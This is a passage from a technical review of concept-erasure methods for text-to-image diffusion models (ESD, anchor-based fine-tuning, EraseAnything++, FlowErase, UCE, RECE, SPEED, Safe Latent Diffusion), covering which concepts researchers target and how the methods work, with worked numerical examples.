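Eleven papers on new methods from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of which content gets the most attention. Ten of them test nudity or pornography. The exception, *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025), suppresses cartoon characters and artistic styles. Ten papers test styles, and six test everyday objects. Four include a harm other than sexual content, but only Cai and colleagues cover all the I2P categories. *Concept Corrector* (2025) adds only "shock", while Zhang, Jin and colleagues and *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) add weapons. Four papers measure the suppression of characters, and only three, including *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), measure the suppression of real people. None of the eleven lists memorised images or social bias among its main targets.

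| Paper | Main targets |
|---|---|
| *Concept Corrector* | Nudity, shock, bird, couch, Van Gogh, Monet |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Minimalist Concept Erasure* | Nudity; gun, knife, drug; five superheroes; Van Gogh, Picasso, Dalí, Monet, Cubism |
| Han and colleagues | Cartoon characters, artistic styles |
| Tu and colleagues | Celebrities, objects, pornography |
| *AEGIS* | Nudity, artists' styles, objects |
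| *Localized Concept Erasure* | Ten objects; Van Gogh, Picasso, Warhol; nudity |
| Cai and colleagues | The seven I2P categories, characters, art styles |
| Li and colleagues | Nudity, gun, church and other objects, artistic style |
| *VisualErase* | Van Gogh, Taylor Swift, nudity |
| *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* | Four celebrities; four painters; Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Grumpy Cat, MacBook; nudity |
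| *Robust Concept Erasure* | Nudity, Van Gogh, church, garbage truck, parachute, tench |

Eleven papers are too few to give exact shares, but other evidence also points to a preference for nudity as the target. All six earlier methods in Moon and colleagues' comparison were tested on unsafe content, but only one was tested on characters or other intellectual property. The public leaderboard in *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods on nudity alone.

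There is no common measure of the harm done by a stolen style, a racist caricature and a fake nude, so it is hard to say how far research attention is out of proportion, though some gaps are clear. The artists who complained in 2022 were worried about their income, but every painter named in the table is dead. Tu and colleagues offer a practical explanation. They left styles out because the quality of an imitation depends heavily on the random starting noise, except for a few famous styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's. Van Gogh is therefore a convenient test case, but the variation in quality doesn't protect lesser-known artists, because a user can generate twenty pictures and keep the best.

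*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* criticises an earlier test set of three white male public figures and replaces them with Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham. This group is more varied, but everyone in it is famous. Tu and colleagues use 130 celebrities, whom a classifier identifies correctly in 87% of the original model's pictures. Such sets are unlikely to include a woman whose former partner makes sexual images of her. None of the eleven papers lists sexual images of an identifiable person as a separate target, although three test both faces and nudity.

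Convenience probably explains much of this, because researchers need thousands of pictures and a program that can check them. Moon and colleagues used a celebrity detector with a reported accuracy of 98%, while their own detector for characters and styles was about 83% accurate. Even people disagree about what counts as hate or humiliation.

### Who chooses the list

Whoever edits the model decides what to erase. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this "active" erasure by model providers with "passive" protection by people who hold the data, such as artists who use Glaze.

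In research papers, the authors choose which concepts to target, sometimes with a language model's help. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to expand "church" into phrases such as "gothic church" and "church tower", so the model's output partly determined what the concept covered. For TwoHamsters, Zhang and colleagues first drew ten risk categories, including "Political", from the policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta and from three academic test sets. To reduce their own cultural blind spots, they had a language model propose pairs while role-playing people of different faiths, ages and occupations. Three experts then checked the results. Pairs that insulted a religion caused disputes over whether they were hate, harassment or humiliation, and the final list has six broader categories, none of them called political.

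Choosing what to suppress can be contentious even when the motive is safety. Two of the ten "inappropriate" themes in Nie and colleagues' collection are Muslims with pork and Muslims drinking alcohol. Such pictures can be meant as insults, but some Muslims do drink, and a developer who prevents a model from showing this is taking a position on how Muslims should behave.

Han and colleagues argue that nobody can list every unwanted concept in advance, because new ones emerge unpredictably. They therefore want methods that can add a target immediately. Such methods would also make it easier to add targets for bad reasons. *CE-SDWV* (2025), itself an erasure paper, warns that erasure can suppress legitimate art and culture, and that the choice of targets can disadvantage some groups or perspectives.

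None of the eleven papers sets out to suppress political imagery, but no technical obstacle prevents their methods from being used that way. A government hostile to churches could erase them with the same method that researchers use to erase churches in a test. A method that stops a model from drawing Obama would also work on an opposition leader, and would block satire as well as deception. Users might not notice, because an edited model typically draws something else, whereas a prompt filter could tell them that it had blocked the request. If developers published the list of erased concepts with the weights, users could at least see what was missing and debate it.

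## How does fine-tuning teach a model not to draw something?

Developers usually fine-tune a trained model to add something, such as a new character, by giving it pictures to imitate. Teaching a model not to draw something is harder because it isn't obvious what the model should predict instead. Kumari and colleagues first tried reversing the usual training, so that the model's error on pictures of the unwanted concept increased. With longer training, the model began to produce noise and also got worse at drawing similar subjects. Most later methods therefore train the model to make a specific prediction when the prompt names the unwanted concept.

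### Steering away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Its goal is to make a picture less probable the better it fits the description of the unwanted concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^\eta}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original parameters, $\theta$ the edited ones, $x$ a picture and $c$ the concept. $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept fits the picture, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose "nudity" fits one picture with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.01. The edit multiplies the odds of generating the second picture rather than the first by 90 at $\eta = 1$, and by 8,100 at $\eta = 2$.

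A diffusion model has no classifier that could supply $P(c \mid x)$, but Bayes' rule expresses it through quantities that the model does handle:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

The next step is to insert this into the goal, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the picture. $P(c)$ drops out because it is the same for every picture, which leaves

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

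Each of these gradients gives the direction in which to change a picture to make it more probable. A result in statistics called Tweedie's formula links them to the noise that the network predicts. The predicted noise points the opposite way, and its length differs by a factor that depends only on the noise level. Since this factor is the same for every term, noise predictions can replace the gradients:

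$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

The arrow means that training pushes the edited model's prediction on the left towards the value on the right. The bracket contains the same difference that classifier-free guidance uses. A negative prompt subtracts such a difference during each image generation, whereas ESD trains the subtraction into the weights.

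The training rule does not follow strictly from the derivation, which starts from the probability of a picture under any prompt, because the rule applies only to predictions for the prompt $c$. How far the effect spreads to other prompts depends on which weights the training changes.

In each training update, the edited model starts drawing a picture from the concept's name and stops partway. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two noise predictions for this half-finished picture, one with the name and one without. The program combines them by the formula and adjusts the edited model to reduce the squared difference between its own prediction and the result. ESD needs no collected pictures of the target, because the model supplies both the half-finished pictures and the direction to avoid. But it can only steer away from what the model associates with the chosen words. For a single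 work, such as *The Starry Night*, Gandikota and colleagues also have a variant that adds noise to a picture of the actual painting instead of having the model draw one.

### One step with numbers

Imagine a latent of only two numbers, where Van Gogh's name affects the first and makes no difference to the second. Suppose the frozen model predicts noise of (0.2, 0.4) without a prompt and (0.5, 0.4) with "Van Gogh". The difference is (0.3, 0). At $\eta = 1$, the desired prediction is

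$$(0.2,\ 0.4) - (0.3,\ 0) = (-0.1,\ 0.4)$$

The edited model begins as a copy of the original, so it predicts (0.5, 0.4). Its squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, all of it from the first number. The update therefore moves that number slightly towards −0.1 and does not push the second in either direction. With $\eta = 3$, the target for the first number would be −0.7, which is much further from the model's normal behaviour. Gandikota and colleagues found that larger values of $\eta$ erase more but also damage other concepts more.

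Guidance then magnifies the edit, so the setting that used to strengthen Van Gogh's style now pushes the image away from it. If the edited model predicts −0.1 for the first number with the name and still predicts 0.2 without it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.1 - 0.2) = -2.05$. The original model would have given $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$.

### Which layers to change

ESD has two main versions, which use the same formula but change different parts of the U-Net. ESD-x, the narrow edit that Gandikota and colleagues recommend for artists' styles, changes only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u, the broad edit that they recommend for nudity, changes only the other layers.

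When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh's style, it removed the style from pictures whose prompts named him and left other painters' styles nearly unchanged. ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures generated in those other styles. This broader effect helps suppress nudity that the prompt doesn't mention. At $\eta = 3$, ESD-u cut the share of flagged pictures in I2P's sexual category from 35% to 12%, while ESD-x cut it only to 23%.

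Erasing a phrase with ESD-x still affects prompts that use different words for the same thing. Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each in a separate model, and then prompted the models for the "Eiffel Tower". The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited ones. They took this as evidence that the method responds to meaning and not just to particular words. But the edited models drew the tower about half as often as the original did, so a developer who erases one description cannot count on having erased the others.

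### Replacing the concept with an anchor

ESD says what to avoid but not what to draw instead. In Kumari and colleagues' method, the anchor concept settles that. To turn Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them with the original model, and made a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". Training then adds noise to a cat picture and makes the prediction for the Grumpy Cat prompt match the prediction for the cat prompt:

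$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_a, t)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert\right]$$

Here $c_a$ is the anchor prompt and $c$ is the target prompt. The full loss also has a weight for the noise level. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the anchor prediction is treated as fixed, so that each update is aimed only at the prediction for Grumpy Cat. This saves the memory needed for a frozen copy, but it works only if the model's predictions for an ordinary cat stay the same during training. Because the target's name contains the word "cat", Kumari and colleagues also keep training the model on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat prompts.

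In the example with two numbers, suppose the model predicts (0.3, 0.4) for "painting". The anchor method would train it to predict the same values for the Van Gogh prompt, which would then produce an ordinary painting. ESD would instead train it to predict (−0.1, 0.4), which lies on the far side of the prediction without a prompt. When $\eta$ is zero, ESD's formula reduces to the prediction without a prompt, so ESD is equivalent to the anchor method with an empty prompt as the anchor.

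Kumari and colleagues also tried pairing Grumpy Cat prompts with ordinary cat pictures and training the model as usual to predict the added noise. This took longer to work and did worse on the characters Nemo and R2D2. For memorised images, paraphrases of the original caption often reproduced the same picture, so the researchers used the paraphrases that did this most often as additional targets and those that did it least often as anchors.

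The anchor method mainly covers prompts like those in its training set. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the famous picture, and they had to erase that title separately. Training on noisy pictures of the target instead of the anchor removed such paintings without the extra step. It also worked slightly better for styles in general, but slightly worse for individual characters.

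### What the choice of anchor changes

Kumari and colleagues tried two other anchors for Grumpy Cat, "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family. Both worked, and the researchers concluded that the choice of anchor hardly matters. That is true for removing the target, but the choice can considerably change the effect on other concepts.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how erasing one thing affects a model's ability to draw others. They used 25 things from five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment). After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 and used an image classifier to check what the model could still draw. With an empty prompt as the anchor, erasing the English springer spaniel removed it completely but made the model worse at drawing the other dogs. Most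 things in the other groups were nearly unaffected. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time and which got worse whichever thing was erased.

They then erased one thing from each group with seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, since "waste collection vehicle" still yields a garbage truck. Unrelated things did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchor in all five groups was something closely related but clearly different, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. This is probably because the network has to change less to turn one spaniel into another than to turn it into nothing in particular.

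Picking a relative by hand for every target would take a lot of work, so Bui and colleagues automated the search:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{c_a}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_a) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_a) \rVert^2$$

The program alternates between choosing an anchor that makes this sum large and changing the weights to make it small. A synonym scores low on the first term because its pictures already resemble the target's. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, favours the concept that the edit is currently harming most, which is usually closely related to the target. Training then protects that concept while using it as the replacement. The anchor can also be a blend of several words. For nudity, the search found "model", "drawing" and "toy", among others.

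In a test that erased five of ten everyday objects together, a classifier's top five guesses included the right object for 95.6% of the pictures of the other five. The original model scored 97.6%, Kumari and colleagues' method 66.5% and ESD 56.1%. These methods differ in more than their anchors, so the test with seven anchors is cleaner evidence that the anchor matters. But that test covers only objects, and a close relative isn't always an acceptable replacement. The nearest relative of a living painter's style may be another living painter's, and replacing one celebrity with a similar one would produce pictures of a different real person.

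### Training against attempts to recover the concept

ESD and the anchor method both train on prompts that the developer thought of. Adversarial training aims to cover other wordings too, by searching during editing for prompts or text embeddings that still bring the concept back and training the model against them. Sun and colleagues name RACE and STEREO as examples of this approach that make erasure more robust.

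The word "adversarial" can also refer to protecting harmless concepts, so a method with it in its name may offer no protection against a determined user. *EraseAnything++* describes EAP, which uses adversarial learning to preserve unrelated content. In the paper's tests, an attack on the prompt made the EAP model produce nudity again 98% of the time, compared with 71% for ESD-u.

### Adapting the loss to FLUX

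Because FLUX predicts velocities instead of noise, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its FLUX tests and calls the two incompatible. The mathematics doesn't support such a strong statement. Flow matching mixes noise $x_0$ and a finished latent $x_1$ along a straight line, with $t$ running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

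The network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which by rearrangement equals $(x_t - x_0)/t$. For a given half-finished picture, a velocity prediction is therefore also a prediction of the noise $x_0$ in another form. ESD's formula carries over directly, and *EraseAnything++* uses it with velocities in place of noise:

$$v_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

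ESD runs on FLUX in this form, but less effectively than the newer methods. One reason may be that FLUX.1 Schnell, the fast version that some of these researchers used, runs by default at a guidance scale of 1, so guidance doesn't magnify the edit as it does in the example above. *EraseAnything++* uses another version, FLUX.1 dev, and sets $\eta$ to 2.

### Which parts of FLUX to edit

Since FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers to edit, *EraseAnything++* trains only the parts of the joint attention that turn the text into queries and keys. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. These additions come to less than 0.01% of the model's size. They are convenient to train but easy to remove if a developer distributes them as a separate file, so the developer has to merge them into the weights before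 releasing the model if the edit is to reach everyone who downloads it.

The velocity formula alone left traces of the concept, so *EraseAnything++* adds a penalty on the attention from image regions to the target word. Manually setting this attention to zero also works, but it fails when the prompt misspells the word, as in "Nikke" for "Nike" or "soccerrs" for "soccer". The method also shuffles the words of each prompt so that training doesn't depend on the target word's position.

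Earlier methods could find related concepts by comparing text embeddings, but this works poorly with FLUX because its text encoder, T5, is built to represent sentences more than single words. The words closest to "nude" in T5's embeddings were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's embeddings are also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, which, according to *EraseAnything++*, makes searching for adversarial prompts too computationally demanding. The method instead takes synonyms from a language toolkit and uses GPT-4o to suggest unrelated concepts. Training then makes the model's internal response to "nude" less like its response to "naked" and more like its responses to the unrelated words.

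The synonyms mattered most for erasure. Without them, a detector found 251 exposed body parts in pictures generated from the I2P prompts, up from 182. Replacing GPT-4o's suggestions with random nouns raised the count only to 186, but it made ordinary pictures somewhat worse.

*EraseAnything++* also lets each update harm the preserved concepts only up to a set tolerance, and corrects any update that would exceed it. Raising the tolerance from zero to 0.2 reduced the number of exposed body parts the detector found from 236 to 160, but worsened FID from 21.43 to 22.83. The developer still has to choose between erasing more and preserving more, but can set a limit on damage instead of guessing the right weights for a simple sum of two losses.

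### Rewarding clean pictures

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains the model using scores for finished pictures instead of a desired prediction at each step. It uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning first developed for language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures and a program scores them. Training then makes pictures that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

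For nudity, the score has two parts. One is the CLIP similarity between the picture and a version of the prompt without nudity, which works much like an anchor. The other comes from a nudity detector and counts signs of unsafe content twice as heavily as signs of safe content. The detector therefore helps define what counts as nudity, and the score gives the model little reward for suppressing anything the detector misses. For objects and styles, the score uses only the CLIP similarity.

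A separate reward protects the rest of the model. On unrelated prompts, pictures score higher if they match the text and lower if they drift from reference images. The program shifts training towards this reward when erasure is going well and back towards the erasure reward when it is not. In a test on a single object, the gas pump, a classifier still recognised it 89% as often as before when the researchers used only the erasure reward, and never when they used both.

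After *FlowErase-RL* erased nudity, the CLIP score on COCO captions rose from 31.33 in the original model to 32.57. The paper presents this as an improvement in general ability, but the training directly rewarded a high CLIP score, partly on prompts from COCO itself, so the increase may only show that the model learned to score higher on CLIP. FID, which the training did not directly reward, improved only slightly, from 21.98 to 21.27.

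### Erasing several concepts at once

Developers usually have more than one concept to erase. Kumari and colleagues combined the training sets for several targets and trained for longer, which worked for four characters or four painters. *EraseAnything++* trains a separate LoRA for each concept and combines them in a weighted sum. This makes it easy to add another concept later, but the LoRAs were never trained to work together.

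Joint training gets harder as the number of concepts grows. When *FlowErase-RL* erased ten objects together, a classifier recognised them only 5.5% as often as before, but FID worsened from the original model's 43.55 to 75.07. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore used *FlowErase-RL* to make twelve edited models, one each for nudity, Van Gogh and ten objects, and then trained a single LoRA to imitate all of them. The LoRA also learned to imitate the frozen original model on ordinary captions, from which the researchers had removed words related to the targets.

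The model in training, called the student, draws a picture by itself in 12 steps. At each step, the program compares its move with the one that the relevant teacher would have made from the same half-finished picture:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \mu_\theta(x_t, t) - \mu_{\phi_k}(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is where the student's move leads, and $\mu_{\phi_k}$ is where teacher $k$'s move would lead. Because the half-finished pictures come from the student, the teachers correct the mistakes it actually makes. Concepts that lag behind get more training time and a larger weight in the loss. When even the hardest concept is going well, the original model serves as the teacher for a larger share of training.

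With all twelve concepts erased, the classifier recognised the ten objects 0.62% as often as before, and FID was 42.05, about the same as for the original model. The number of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 602 to 66. Erasing everything jointly left 168 with *FlowErase-RL* and 482 with ESD. Without the adaptive weighting, the original model's influence grew too strong, and about a third of the exposed body parts remained.

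Sun and colleagues write that the method needs no tuning for individual concepts, but they gave nudity four times the usual share of training and three times the usual weight at the start. They explain that so many ordinary captions describe people that what the student learns from the original model would otherwise outweigh the erasure. The test also erased all ten of its objects, leaving none to measure damage to similar things. The student's results also depend on its teachers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Sun and colleagues lacked the computing power for other teachers and used ESD models, the student's images still showed 356 exposed body parts, compared with 357 for the ESD teacher. Each new concept needs its own teacher and another round of training, which is manageable for twelve concepts but would take a lot of computing for thousands of artists.

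## Can a concept be suppressed without retraining?

Two approaches can suppress a concept without retraining. One calculates new weights for some parts of the model directly, in about a second, whereas fine-tuning reaches new weights through hundreds or thousands of small corrections. The other leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes each time the model generates an image. The two approaches differ in who can switch them off.

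### Calculating new weights in one step

Each cross-attention layer contains two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn a word's text embedding $c$ into a key $W_kc$ and a value $W_vc$. The key and value don't depend on the partly denoised image, so a developer can change what a word contributes without running the model. To suppress Kelly McKernan's style, for example, the developer needs new matrices that turn McKernan's name into the key and value that the original matrices produced for "art".

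TIME, the method for changing a model's default assumptions, expresses this as a least-squares problem:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert Wc_i - W_{\text{old}}c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Here $c_i$ are the embeddings of the targets, $c_i^*$ those of their anchors, $W_{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix and $W$ the new one. The sum is small when each target produces the output of its anchor. The other term penalises any change to the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Because everything is squared, there is a single minimum, where the derivative is zero:

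$$\sum_i (Wc_i - W_{\text{old}}c_i^*)c_i^T + \lambda(W - W_{\text{old}}) = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives the answer in one formula, known as a closed-form solution:

$$W = \left(\sum_i W_{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^T + \lambda W_{\text{old}}\right)\left(\sum_i c_ic_i^T + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The penalty treats all directions in the embedding space alike, so it doesn't specially protect concepts close to the target. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a list of concepts to preserve. For every concept $c_j$ on the list, the method, UCE, adds the term $\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j \rVert^2$ to the sum. This term grows if the edit changes that concept's output. The solution keeps its form, with $W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T$ added to the first bracket and $c_jc_j^T$ to the second.

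### A worked example

Imagine embeddings of only two numbers, and let the original matrix be the identity, so that each word's output equals its embedding. The target, "Van Gogh", is (1, 0), the anchor, "art", is (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Without a preserve list, the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 + 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

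Van Gogh's output moves from (1, 0) to about (0.09, 0.91), which is close to the output for "art". Suppose Monet's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps heavily with Van Gogh's. Monet's output then moves from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.07, 1.33), although the developer never meant to change it, because the matrix handles the first number in the same way for every painter.

Adding Monet to the preserve list with a weight of 1 changes the matrix to

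$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.19 & 0.84 \\ 0.81 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

Monet's output is now about (0.66, 0.74), much closer to where it started. Van Gogh's is about (0.19, 0.81), so the edit erases him slightly less. The formula compromises between erasing Van Gogh and preserving Monet, so it does neither fully.

As a side effect, the preserve list also changes the output for "art" from (0, 1) to (0.84, 0.16), which resembles Van Gogh's old output. The embeddings in this example have only two numbers, so two requirements determine almost the whole matrix, and the outputs for other concepts change with it. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, which leaves far more room to change one concept without affecting others, but only the general penalty protects concepts that aren't on the list.

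### What UCE can do

UCE uses the same formula for several purposes and changes only the anchor. For an artist's style the anchor is a general word such as "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. To correct a bias, the developer keeps "doctor" as its own anchor but mixes in some "male" or "female", generates test pictures, and adjusts the amounts until the proportions are right. The program then puts the corrected profession on the preserve list so later edits don't disturb it. On a scale from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (only one sex), the average imbalance across the professions Gandikota and colleagues tested fell from 0.67 to 0.22. "Carpenter" fell from 0.92 to 0.06, but "developer" only from 0.90 to 0.51.

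"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" also repeated the test in which ESD had erased ten everyday objects, one per model. With UCE, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, about a fifth as often as with ESD, and it recognised the other nine objects as often as before. UCE did this without a preserve list, probably because the objects, which include a church, a golf ball and a French horn, have little in common.

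Artists' styles are harder to separate. From a list of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 barely affected ordinary pictures, with an FID of 15.09 against 14.49 for the original model, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40. They conclude that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. However, erasing more artists also meant preserving fewer, so the test cannot show which of the two caused the damage. In another test they erased only ten artists, and needed to preserve about 500 to leave unlisted artists almost unchanged.

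### RECE: repeating the edit

UCE redirects the embedding of a chosen word, but other embeddings can still produce the same pictures. In the first version of the example, without a preserve list, the embedding (11, −10) produces exactly (1, 0), the output for Van Gogh before the edit, though ordinary words are unlikely to have such an embedding.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this weakness into a method called RECE. After a UCE edit, the program looks for the embedding $c'$ that comes closest to restoring the target's old outputs in all the edited matrices:

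$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2$$

This problem also has a closed-form solution. When Gong and colleagues fed the resulting embedding to a model from which UCE had erased nudity, the model drew nude people again. RECE therefore erases $c'$ too, then solves for the next such embedding and repeats the process. The penalty on the length of $c'$ limits the damage by pulling $c'$ toward zero, since erasing an embedding of zero would change nothing. When the researchers left the penalty out, the model drew unrelated things poorly.

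RECE erased nudity in three rounds. After the third, the derived embeddings no longer produced nude pictures, and erasing more of them would only have harmed the model. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and 3,720 seconds for ESD on the same graphics card.

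RECE still depends on what the model associates with the starting word. When Gong and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "nudity", the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. The derived embeddings have the same bias, and RECE reduced female nudity on I2P by 96% but male nudity by only 82%. Repeating the erasure also doesn't block every prompt that produces nudity. An automated search for prompts that bring it back succeeded on 65% of test prompts against RECE, compared with 80% against UCE.

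### SPEED: edits that spare other concepts

UCE balances erasing against preserving, so it always does some damage to the concepts on its preserve list, and the damage accumulates as the number of targets grows. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rules out this damage by allowing only changes $\Delta$ to the matrix for which $\Delta c_j = 0$ for every preserved concept $c_j$. The directions that such a change can use form the preserved concepts' null space.

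In the example with two numbers, the change must have no effect on Monet's direction, (0.8, 0.6), so it can act only on the direction at right angles to it, (0.6, −0.8). With the same penalty of 0.1, Van Gogh's output moves to about (0.22, 0.78), almost as far as with UCE's preserve list, while Monet's stays at exactly (0.8, 0.6). But the guarantee covers only listed concepts, and "art" is not on the list, so its output moves to about (1.04, −0.04), very close to where Van Gogh's used to be.

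A longer list would protect more concepts, but each independent concept on it removes one direction in which the edit can act, and 768 of them would leave none. An earlier null-space method for language models handles a long list by also allowing directions that slightly affect the preserved concepts, so it no longer guarantees that they stay unchanged. Li and colleagues instead shorten the list. They calculate how much the edit would affect each concept if nothing were protected, and drop those it would affect less than average. They then add slight variations of the remaining concepts to protect nearby embeddings too. They also keep the embeddings of the empty prompt and of the marker that opens each prompt completely fixed, because every picture depends on them.

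The researchers added these steps one by one while erasing Van Gogh, and used FID to measure how much images in the styles of four other artists changed. The basic null-space method scored 50.43 and the full version 29.35. Dropping the barely affected concepts lowered FID the most, from 48.17 to 38.02.

SPEED's advantage over UCE is clearest when many concepts are erased. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and tested the model on 100 others, whom a celebrity detector recognised in 90% of the unedited model's pictures. The detector recognised these others in 86% of pictures after SPEED and 21% after UCE. It still recognised the erased celebrities in 6% of pictures after SPEED and in none after UCE, but UCE's zero means little because the edited model could hardly draw anything on request, with its CLIP score on ordinary captions down from 26.53 to 13.49. MACE, which trains a separate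 LoRA for each person before a closed-form step, kept the 100 others recognisable in 80% of pictures but took 29 minutes, compared with SPEED's five seconds.

SPEED erases less thoroughly by some measures. For the cartoon dog Snoopy, it lowered the CLIP score from 28.51 to 23.50, whereas RECE lowered it to 18.38. Li and colleagues argue that lowering the score further once Snoopy has disappeared is "over-erasure" and only harms other concepts. Whether they are right depends on how much of a trace the developer can tolerate, and a trace of Snoopy matters less than a trace of a real person's face.

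Researchers have applied closed-form edits to other parts of a model and to larger sets of targets. Kim and Qi describe ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, and EMCID, which makes over 1,000 changes at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats UCE's calculation so that many entries of the new matrix are zero. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline because UCE doesn't depend on one architecture, but notes that closed-form methods vary in how well they preserve unrelated features.

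### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering each step

A negative prompt steers the whole picture away from the unwanted words at every step, even where the picture has nothing to do with them. Safe Latent Diffusion tries to intervene only where the prompt is leading towards the unwanted concept. It adds a term $\gamma$ to the formula for classifier-free guidance:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \gamma\right]$$

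$$\gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt and $c_S$ is the text that describes the unwanted content. The bracket in $\gamma$ is the direction towards that content. The factor $\mu$ decides, separately for each number in the latent, how much of it to subtract:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S, t) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

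with $\phi = s_S\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S, t)\right]$. Schramowski and colleagues print "max" in place of "min", but their text explains that they limit the factor to avoid distorted pictures, which requires "min". The scale $s_S$ is so large, from 200 to 5,000, that $\mu$ is in practice nearly always 0 or 1. The threshold $\tau$ therefore determines which parts of the latent the method changes.

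Suppose the network predicts (0.2, 0.4) without a prompt, (0.48, 0.7) with the user's prompt and (0.5, 0.4) with the unwanted text, and that $\tau$ is 0.01. For the first number, the difference between the user's prompt and the unwanted text is −0.02, which is below $\tau$, so $\mu$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.3. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is $0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.28 - 0.3) = 0.05$, where ordinary guidance would have given 2.3. For the second number, the difference is 0.3, so $\mu$ is 0 and ordinary guidance's result of 2.65 is unchanged. The method has cancelled the part of the prompt that resembles the unwanted text and kept the rest.

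The comparison is crude because it tests only whether the difference is below the threshold. It therefore also selects numbers for which the user's prediction is far below the unwanted one, even though the two predictions then have little in common.

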